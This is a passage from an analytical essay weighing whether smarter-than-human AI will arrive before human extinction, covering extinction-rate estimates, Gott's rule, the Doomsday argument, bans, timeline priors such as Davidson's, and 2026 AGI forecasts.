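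Machines score highest on tasks with a definite answer that someone can check within hours or days. But "nearly all kinds of thinking" also includes deciding which scientific question is worth ten years of work, running a company through a bad decade, and noticing that a colleague is about to resign. Nobody has a good test for abilities like these, partly because the results take so long. A machine could get full marks on every existing benchmark and still be worse at them than the best people. A sceptic can fairly say that the claim is unproven for these abilities, though in March it was also unproven for unfamiliar games.

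The methods behind these results are also the kind Chalmers expected to be extendible. The companies trained their systems by machine learning, without copying a brain or repeating evolution. Machine learning may stall before it produces the abilities that nobody can yet test. If it does, engineers can still study the human brain, and they will have a few million years to try other methods.

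## Whether humanity will last long enough and will want it

Engineers will have a few million years to build a smarter-than-human intelligence only if humanity survives that long, and they will use the time only if somebody still wants one. Chalmers covered both conditions with the phrase "absent defeaters", which he attached to every step of his argument.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers used the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motive, since people might lose interest in smarter machines or fear them enough to forbid them. He thought motive was the more likely obstacle.

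The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and complained that this condition made it empty. If a defeater can be any human or natural obstacle, the conclusion is only that something will happen unless it doesn't. Chalmers's paper of the following year contains an answer, though it does not name Pigliucci. The condition covers only a failure to use a capacity that people have. If nobody could copy a brain or find another route to machine intelligence, people would lack the capacity, and his argument would be wrong. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry, since a lack of resources could count as either a lack of capacity or a failure to use it.

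That answer works only if the conclusion keeps the condition. The claim about the next few million years is unconditional, so its defenders need to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) argued that humanity's destruction is close to certain. He reasoned that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably in one, and its superintelligent creators would destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations unobserved, as scientists leave programs running overnight, and would have little to fear from them. Neither has any evidence about how the creators of simulations behave. Even on Prinz's account, we would be destroyed before we built AI++, so we could still build AI+, the lower level, first.

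### Arrival against extinction

Suppose that smarter-than-human intelligence has the same chance, a, of arriving each year, and that humanity has the same chance, e, of dying out. In most years neither happens. In the first year that one of them does, the odds are a to e that it is the arrival. The chance of arrival before extinction is therefore

a/(a + e).

If a is 1 in 100,000 and e is 1 in a million, the chance is 10/11, or about 91%. If e is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to 1/101, or about 1%. The chance depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so if a were 1 in 100, an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 would again give about 91%.

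So for the claim to be true, humanity only has to last until the event, not for the full three million years. But Ann left extinction out of her 95% estimate in the opening example. Her rate of arrival was one in a million a year. If the extinction rate were the same, her probability would be just under 50%.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant. It also assumes that human extinction would rule out a smarter-than-human intelligence, which ignores the small chance of a successor species. Finally, it treats the two events as independent, although the same scientific progress could raise both rates.

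### How often species die out

Mammal species last about two million years on average, an extinction rate of 1 in 2 million a year. At that rate, we would have a 22% chance of surviving another three million years. But if the chance of a smarter-than-human intelligence arising were 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of it arising before we went extinct would be 95%. Some species in the fossil record ended only by evolving into others, and our descendants could do the same without losing the ability to build machines.

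Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead used how long humans have already survived to bound the natural extinction rate. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so the true rate from natural causes is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which makes that rate unlikely but not absurd. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

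These are upper limits, and the real rate could be far below them. Estimates of a mammal species' chance of extinction, based on fossils and genetic family trees, range from about 1 in 560,000 a year to 1 in 43 million. Mass extinctions, counted generously, have happened about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound, but few of them can be deadly enough to threaten humanity's survival. The worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

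A selection effect might make our record misleading, since a species that died out early would leave nobody to study the question. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. To illustrate one of them, suppose that humans typically die out after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to become capable of science. A few lucky populations would still get there, but they would take only about 1,000 years on average, because slower ones would usually have died out first. Our own history is much longer, which is evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, correcting for the selection effect loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

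The correction could be much larger if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then every scientist would see a long human history, however dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, and point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing of some steps varied a good deal, but the timing of science may not vary as much. The extinction rates of other mammals are better evidence of how dangerous the past was, because our existence does not depend on them in the same way.

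### Risks of our own making

These bounds don't cover the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or anything else our ancestors didn't face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. By his estimate, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's loosest bound on the risk from all natural causes.

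In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the three, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. The term covers extinction and lesser disasters that permanently destroy humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. Ord offered the number as a judgement about the right order of magnitude. Critics think some of his estimates for individual risks are too high, especially the one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and there is no record of similar events to check the overall figure against.

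If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million.

But one in six is too high a value for e. The largest part of it, a risk of about one in ten, comes from AI that escapes human control. That part should be left out, because if a machine smarter than people killed them all, the claim would already have come true. The rest of Ord's estimate is a risk of roughly 7% per century, or 1 in 1,300 a year. The table compares this rate with the mammal average.

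| Average wait for smarter-than-human intelligence | Chance it comes before extinction at 1 in 2 million a year | Chance at 1 in 1,300 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 5,000 years | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100,000 years | 95% | 1.3% |
| 1 million years | 67% | 0.1% |

If present dangers last, the claim that a smarter-than-human intelligence will arise within a few million years depends heavily on it arriving early. The long period makes the claim look safe, but humanity would be extinct for most of it.

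But it is hard to believe that a risk this large would stay constant. Ord expects humanity either to reduce it or to succumb to it fairly soon. If the risk started at one in six and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 70%. If it fell much more slowly, to one in twelve in the second century, one in eighteen in the third and so on, the chance of surviving three million years would be about 16%. Better vaccines, treaties that reduce arsenals, and settlements on other planets that one disaster could not destroy together could all lower the risk. But new technologies may keep creating new dangers, and some of them may give small groups the power to kill billions.

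Uncertainty about the extinction rate also raises the chance of arrival. Suppose a is 1 in 100,000, and there is a 90% chance that e is permanently 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is permanently 1 in a million. The overall chance of arrival is then 90% of 1% plus 10% of 91%, or about 10%. Putting the average of the two extinction rates into the formula gives only about 1%, because it underweights the safe future, which is unlikely but accounts for most of the chance of arrival.

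The lower rows of the right-hand column also describe a strange civilisation. Its members would be inventive enough to threaten their own existence every century, yet would need 100,000 years or more to build a machine that outperforms them. Given what machines could already do by late 2026, that combination is possible, but I would not expect a defender of either view to start from it.

### Gott's rule

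Some researchers have tried to forecast how long humanity will last without listing any dangers. In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts, he reasoned that nothing made the date of his visit special, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life was over, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters were over, it had two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

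Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, uses a 95% range. There is a 95% chance of observing something in the middle 95% of its life, after the first fortieth and before the last. If one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If thirty-nine fortieths have passed, it is 1/39 as long. For a species 200,000 years old, that gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. More generally, the chance that something will last at least Y times its present age again is

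1/(1 + Y).

By Gott's rule, we have a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, of lasting another three million years, which is 15 times our age so far. Smarter-than-human intelligence could still arrive before we go extinct. If it took 100,000 years to arrive on average, the chance of that would be about 72% under the same rule.

Gott has tested the rule on plays, governments and heads of state. He could check its predictions for 312 of the world leaders who were in office on the day he published it in 1993, and 295 of them, almost 95%, left office within the predicted range.

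Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this success doesn't justify the forecasts. Suppose you wake up in a lecture that you know lasts an hour. Before you look at a clock, you are equally likely to be anywhere in it, and Gott's percentages are correct. Once you see that ten minutes have passed, you know that fifty remain, so you don't need Gott's rule. In general, someone who learns a thing's age should start with what they already believed about its total lifespan, rule out the lifespans it has already exceeded, and forecast from the rest.

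Dogs illustrate the same point. The rule gives a ten-week-old puppy an even chance of dying within ten weeks, and a fourteen-year-old dog an even chance of living to twenty-eight. Both forecasts are absurd, but a 95% range is so wide that it will be right for most dogs in a mixed group. Gott accepts that the rule shouldn't be applied only to the youngest or oldest dogs. He also agrees that records of lifespans give narrower forecasts, but says we have no such records for intelligent species.

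Caves would use Gott's rule only for something with no identifiable timescale. Humanity does not fit that description well, since we know how long mammal species last and something about the dangers we have created. Gott notes that the mammal record gives a similar range for us, from 50,000 to 7.4 million years. The upper ends of the two ranges nearly agree, but the lower ends differ about tenfold. The mammal record also implies an even chance of lasting another 1.4 million years, compared with only 200,000 under Gott's rule.

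The answer also depends on which age is used. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for 81 years, which would give a nuclear-armed humanity between two and about 3,200 more years. Using the age of the genus *Homo* would give the genus between 51,000 and 78 million more years.

### The Doomsday argument

Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the Doomsday argument, which is based on numbers of people instead of years. It applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to the order of births. As with the numbered rooms, a low birth number is evidence for a smaller total number of people ever born.

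About 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion, and you start out 99% confident of the larger number. If you treat your place in the order of births as a random draw, that place is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so your confidence in the smaller total should rise from 1% to about 91%.

By the same reasoning, there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all people who will ever live, in which case fewer than 2.2 trillion are still to come. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, they would all be born within roughly 17,000 years, though a smaller population would take longer.

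Critics object that this leaves out what a person can learn from having been born at all. Gott discusses a version of this objection in which a traveller arrives in an unknown town, where trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first one he sees is number 100. He has some reason to think that the town has a few hundred trams, not many thousands. But if he was born there, he should also consider that more people are born in large towns, which tend to have more trams. That raises the probability of a large number of trams by exactly as much as the low tram number reduces it.

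This reasoning, applied to humanity, is the self-indication assumption (SIA), that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. In the example above, SIA would multiply the odds of the larger total by a thousand, and birth order would then divide them by a thousand, leaving the original 99%. Gott replies that the cancellation works with real data about the sizes of towns, but not with a deliberately vague starting assumption. Anyone who rejects SIA because of its odd implications about infinite universes needs another answer to the Doomsday argument.

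One problem is that nobody has said who belongs in the count. If it includes only humans, it could end because our descendants become a different species or because machines replace us, and either could make the claim true. If it includes every thinking being, most of them may live on other planets, and we can infer little about our place among them from our place among humans. Because the conclusion varies this much with the choice of group, the argument is poor evidence for any particular value of e.

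### Could a ban last a million years?

Humanity could also survive and decide against creating smarter minds. Chalmers thought that active prevention by legal, financial or military means was entirely possible, but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely.

A ban has an even chance of lasting a million years only if the risk that it fails averages less than about 1 in 1.4 million a year. A ban with a 1-in-1,000 risk of failing each year would be an extraordinary political achievement, but it would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Many governments would also have to keep it. If each of 200 countries had a 1-in-100,000 chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others, one of them would break it about every 500 years on average.

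A country that broke a ban on creating such an intelligence might need decades to succeed, and other countries could stop it in that time if they noticed. A lasting ban would probably have to cover powerful computers, parts of brain science, and the selection and editing of embryos, as well as finished machines. It would become harder to enforce if computing grew cheaper.

The longest examples of people giving up a useful technology lasted a few centuries, and 250 years is only 1/4,000 of a million. Japan's rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, and guns regained their importance only after American warships arrived in 1853. Historians dispute how far the country had given them up. China stopped sending out its large ocean fleets in the 1430s and restricted private trade by sea for over a century.

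Modern treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but the larger nuclear powers kept theirs. Bans on cloning human babies have done better. Many countries adopted them after Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. But cloning gives a government no advantage over its rivals, whereas a machine that could outthink their scientists would give it a large one. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might block such research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

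That reason would disappear under a single world government. A government could also hand enforcement to machines, which can copy their instructions exactly and need not change their values from one generation to the next. This is the most plausible way for a ban to last far longer than any human institution has. But if the enforcing machine had to outthink everyone who tried to evade it, it would itself be a smarter-than-human intelligence. A less capable system might be enough if it controlled every factory that made advanced chips.

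Reluctance without a ban seems less durable. Most people could regard smarter minds as pointless or wicked for thousands of years, but one capable group that disagreed would be enough to create them. Values could also change many times over 100,000 generations. Reluctance would hold best if the project stayed so expensive that only a whole society could afford it, because a few enthusiasts could not act alone.

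### Collapse and recovery

A disaster that destroyed civilisation without killing everyone would interrupt the research, but survivors could start again. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived 3,000 years ago. After the last ice age, farming began independently in several parts of the world, and writing in at least three. Survivors would have the crops that earlier farmers bred, scrap metal and some of our books, but less coal and oil within easy reach.

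If advanced civilisation always collapsed after 1,000 years and took 10,000 to recover, three million years would contain about 270 cycles, giving people about 270,000 years in which they could do the research. If the chance of success in each of those years were 1 in 100,000, the total chance would still be about 93%.

Recovery could take much longer. *Homo sapiens* lived for most of its history without farming, perhaps because the climate was too cold and unstable. If civilisation collapsed during another ice age, survivors might not be able to farm again until it ended. If each recovery took 100,000 years, the window would contain only about 30,000 years of advanced civilisation, and the chance would fall to 26%.

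Each collapse might also cause human extinction. If each recovery took 10,000 years, each advanced period would have about a 1% chance of producing a smarter-than-human intelligence. If the following collapse had a 1% chance of killing everyone, extinction would be about as likely to come first as such an intelligence.

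## How to spread probability over possible dates

The chance that a smarter-than-human intelligence arrives before humanity dies out depends on its chance of arriving each year. Arguments that such an intelligence is possible don't give that yearly chance. Estimating it also requires a claim about how fast research will go. Chalmers's emulation argument, for example, gives a date only because one of its premises is that people will be able to copy a brain "before long", by which he means within centuries. Without those words, the argument would work equally well whether engineers took 50 years or 50,000.

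### Not knowing how to build it

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky repeated his objection to Aaronson that people confuse ignorance with knowledge when they conclude, as they often do, that such a machine must be far off because nobody knows how to build it. He wrote that important technologies very often seem decades away when they are five years away. In 1901, for instance, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

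An observation is evidence for a distant date only if it is more likely when the date is distant than when it is near. Suppose experts would find the problem baffling 80% of the time if the solution were five years away, and 95% of the time if it were 500 years away. Their bafflement favours the distant date by only 95 to 80. Someone who initially thought the two dates equally likely would raise the probability of the distant one from 50% to 54%.

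Not knowing the date isn't evidence that it is near, either. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter responded to Yudkowsky's essay by saying that AI had been "ten years away" since before the commenter was born. Physicists have been similarly optimistic about fusion power since the 1950s.

### Two ways of being ignorant

Someone with no idea of the date could give every year the same probability, which is called a uniform distribution. If the distribution covers three million years, the probability for the next century is 1 in 30,000.

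Forecasters could use a log-uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to each tenfold stretch of time. There are six such stretches between 10 years and 10 million years, so the span from 10 to 100 years gets a 1 in 6 chance, as does the span from one million to 10 million years.

Both people can say they know nothing about the date, yet one gives the coming century about 5,000 times as much probability as the other does. Evidence rarely closes a gap that large. The table shows their probabilities after both see evidence that is 10 or 100 times as likely if the date is within a century as if it is later.

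| Evidence for a date within a century | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 17% |
| 10 times as likely | 0.03% | 67% |
| 100 times as likely | 0.3% | 95% |

The case for the uniform distribution is that we have no reason to favor any particular year. But anyone who spreads the probability evenly over three million years must be 99% sure that the wait will exceed 30,000 years, which is a strong claim to make without evidence about the date. The result also depends on where the distribution ends. If it ran for 30 million years instead, the next century's share would fall to 1 in 300,000, even though we would have learned nothing new about that century. And because the total must reach 100% by the end, each year that passes without a smarter-than-human intelligence makes its arrival in the following year more likely.

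A uniform distribution suits an event with about the same small chance in every year of the window. The evolution of another technological species after our extinction might be such an event. AI research is different because people began it about 70 years ago and now do far more of it each year than they did then.

The log-uniform distribution suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how long the wait will be. The choice of end date also affects it less. Extending the range to 100 million years only reduces the probability of a wait between 10 and 100 years from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7.

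Where the distribution begins matters more. If it begins at ten years, it rules out the next decade, which many forecasters now consider the most likely. If it began at one day, 37% of the probability would fall within the next ten years, because there are more than three tenfold increases between one day and ten years.

The answer also changes if we measure from 1956, when AI became a research field, instead of from today. Suppose the total time from 1956 to success is log-uniform between 10 years and 10 million. Given that seventy years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next hundred is about 7.5%, and the median remaining wait is about 26,000 years. This contradicts Yudkowsky's remark to Aaronson that such a spread implies waiting about as long again as people have already waited. His remark follows from Gott's rule, but it is wrong for a distribution with such a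 distant upper limit.

A person can divide their confidence between distributions. Someone who is 99% confident in the uniform distribution and gives the log-uniform one the remaining 1% should put the chance of such an intelligence arising within a century at about 1 in 600, which is 50 times the uniform distribution's 1 in 30,000. Only someone almost certain that the uniform distribution is right should give an estimate close to 1 in 30,000.

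### Learning from years of failure

A third approach starts from the record of research so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone who went into isolation in 1956 should expect. Each year this person hears only how much AI research people have done and that it has not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

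The simplest answer is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, 64 years of failure give 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and 91% within ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly, so the rule's estimates start far too high and are still too high after 64 failures.

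Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting chance. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, and v measures how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 100. After a century of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 200 if v is 1, 1 in 110 if v is 10, and 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson prefers a value of 1 because the reaction to failure seems too weak at 10 and too strong at 0.1.

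When v is 1, the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + n − 1 + k). The table uses this formula with 64 years of failure for Davidson's forecast from 2020 to 2036, and 70 years for the two longer periods.

| Chance in the first year | By 2036 | Next 100 years | Next 3 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 46% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 21% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.52% | 3.2% | 99.9% |

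In all three rows, success within three million years is nearly certain, but the probabilities for the next century differ by a factor of 14. The last column assumes that people keep trying every year and that AGI is possible. In his final estimate, Davidson gave a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, and including that here would change the last column far more than any choice of N.

The result for the next century depends mostly on N, and there is little evidence for its value. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years, but such a list leaves out the fields that failed. He also cited a finding that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though proving a conjecture isn't much like building a thinking machine. He settled on 1 in 300, with a preferred range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in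 100, and called all his arguments for it fairly weak.

The start date for the count can also matter. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, counting from 2000 gives a 12% chance by 2036, and counting from 1956 gives 8.9%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives only 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the figure rose to 5%.

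Growth in research or computing power may also be a better unit than calendar years. If each 1% increase in the total amount of research counts as one attempt, a fast-growing field makes many attempts a year. Counting this way raises Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting increases in computing power instead raises it to 15%. He combined the three methods to get 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

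A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's method, objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This is fair as a description of research, since nobody makes one separate attempt at AGI each year. But the calculation doesn't depend on the attempts being real. When v is 1, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means an even chance of success within 299 years of work, and people can debate that directly.

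Another objection is that AGI might need several separate advances. Davidson tried a version that assumed three independent advances were still missing and used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of each. The chance of having all three was 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120. Requiring more advances therefore lowers the chance of AGI arriving early much more than the chance of it arriving within a century.

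The more serious weakness, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) also notes, is that the method ignores how close today's machines are to general ability. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from that point. Six more years without success have since lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The rule would give 1 in 370 whether machines had made no progress in those years or had passed many new tests.

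### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters who take recent progress into account disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison, that the *State of AI Report*, a widely read annual review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Nobody will be able to say for certain whether that prediction came true. By the report's own grading, two of its ten predictions from the previous year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

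| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can take over the programming at an AI company | 2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
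| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the experts' median date for such a system as 2050, assuming that one will exist before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%, so the unconditional median is later. The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good records in past forecasting contests, gave 2047 under the same condition.

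The AI Impacts survey asked 2,778 researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median dates for the two milestones in the table are 69 years apart, even though the milestones sound almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The date for the task version was 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. Because the answers change this much with the wording and within a year, they are rough impressions.

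Forecasts from October and November 2026 are mostly earlier. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) recounts that he had said five to ten years in December 2025. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis has acknowledged that he speaks urgently partly to get governments and the public to pay attention, which is a reason to discount his dates a little. By 19 November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) was reporting on the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027,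 though their best guesses may be later.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October. It defined AGI as matching a well-trained person over a broad range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five, and 4% thought it impossible. Cybernews also asked about systems that considerably surpass the best experts in many fields, which are closer to the claim about the next few million years. Only 6% thought such a system existed, while 21% expected one in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25 years. The sample is small and may not be typical of AI researchers.

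Most of these milestones require less than outperforming the most capable people at nearly all kinds of thinking. A machine could take over programming at an AI company and still be poor at diplomacy. If machines reach the less demanding milestones first, the date for smarter-than-human intelligence will be later than most of the dates in the table. Some forecasters expect a gap of months, because automated researchers would speed up the remaining work, while others expect a gap of decades.

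### What sceptics of near dates argue

One argument is that current systems lack something essential. Hassabis himself says that they lose track of information over long tasks, make basic mistakes in reasoning, and don't keep learning from new experiences. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

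AGI could still arrive soon even if it needs a breakthrough. About 66% of the same researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given this answer and also said that a breakthrough was needed. It is also hard to predict when a breakthrough will come, as Yudkowsky said, and more people are now looking for this one than ever before.

Sceptics can also point out that AI has not yet had a large effect on total output or employment, although it has done well on one test after another. If machines could replace most skilled workers, companies should be replacing them. This may be partly because companies need time to reorganise, as factories needed decades to make full use of electric motors. But the longer the delay lasts, the more it will suggest that the tests leave out something that jobs require.

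Another reason for doubt is that AI companies have been increasing their spending on computing much faster than the economy has been growing, which they can't do for long. A cost that tripled every year would be 243 times as large after five years. Progress that depended on such growth would slow once investors could no longer provide enough money, or power stations enough electricity. That would make success in the 2040s much less likely than we would expect by extrapolating directly from the 2020s, but it wouldn't rule out success before the slowdown.

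### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have been both too early and too late. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Since "more probable than not" can mean as little as 51%, the miss alone is weak evidence about his judgement. But his argument about what such a machine would do was not evidence about when it would be built, and confidence in the first can easily lead to unwarranted confidence in the second.

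In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, predicted a singularity by 2021, using an argument that Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles every two years of work, then machines that do the work will double their own speed after two years, again after one more year, again after six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years. The argument applies only once machines match human researchers, so he needed another way to estimate when that would happen. He extrapolated from hardware trends, which were easy to measure, although nobody knew what software the hardware would have to run. He later withdrew both the date and the method. He had made this prediction before he warned Aaronson not to conclude that AI is far off just because we don't know how to build it.

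In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arise between 2005 and 2030, so he could still be right. Such a range is more useful than a single year because readers can see how uncertain the forecaster is and when to call the forecast wrong.

Aaronson erred in the other direction with his guess of "many more centuries or millennia". In a comment under *The Singularity Is Far*, he explained that the figure assumed no "black swans", meaning surprises that would change the whole problem, and that this was far from a safe assumption. He had cut this caveat from his draft in case it confused people, then restored it after a reader questioned him. His estimate therefore left out the futures that held most of the chance of an early date. Another commenter, William Newman, argued that engineers usually find a workable design within about a decade of getting hardware that can run it.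 He expected hardware comparable to the brain to become fairly affordable by about 2018, which implied human-level AI by about 2028. It is too early to judge that forecast, but it looks far better now than it did then.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize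 problems. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

Todd attributes part of his error to the speed-up in AI progress after 2024. He could not tell whether it would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would pass tests, but they were right to expect little effect on the economy by now.

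AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. But the site deliberately collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and five is a very small sample. The two records are compatible if famous individuals have predicted advances too early and panels and surveys have predicted them too late. Todd found that AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

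### Why the tail stays long

Recent progress should move probability towards early dates. Machines have passed a wide range of hard tests within a few years, and such progress is more likely if they will soon surpass people than if they are about to stall.

The same progress gives almost no evidence about how long a stall would last. If current methods stopped improving in 2035, the test results of 2026 would look the same whether the missing idea took 1,000 years or 100,000 to find. So the evidence reduces the total probability of late dates without changing how that probability is divided among them.

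The log-uniform distribution initially assigns a probability of 1/6 to dates 10 to 100 years away and 4/6 to dates more than 1,000 years away. Evidence that is 10 times as likely if the date is within a century as if it is later raises the first probability to 67% and lowers the second to 27%. That 27% is divided equally among four tenfold stretches, so the last, from one million to ten million years, has nearly 7%.

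Failure would also lengthen the remaining wait. If researchers spent the next century trying with far more money and computing power than anyone had before, and still failed, the problem would be harder than people now think. Davidson's rule includes this effect. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median remaining wait is 369 years, and the chance of waiting more than ten times that long is 1 in 11. If the yearly chance were known and never changed, the chance of waiting more than ten times the median would be only about 1 in 1,000.

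Late dates also become more likely if a collapse or a long ban stops the research, and we cannot find out how long either would last by testing machines.

None of this supports a chance as low as 1 in 30,000 for the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance of a somewhat easier milestone before 2100, and the panel has tended to underestimate how fast progress would be. Ben's 60% for the next hundred years, in the opening example, is therefore reasonable, even if he thinks the panel's 80% is too high. To justify her 0.01%, Ann would have to know that nearly all present research is on the wrong track and will stay there for generations.

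## Whether an event counts for less because it is far off

Ann expects a smarter-than-human intelligence to arise in about a million years. If she is right, does its arrival matter less than if it were ten years away? Economists face a similar question about dams, pensions and climate policy. They usually answer it with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people must wait for it.

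### The Ramsey formula

The standard formula for the rate goes back to a 1928 article by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, derives it by asking what yearly return a small investment must earn to do more good later than spending the money would do now. The answer is

r = δ + ηg

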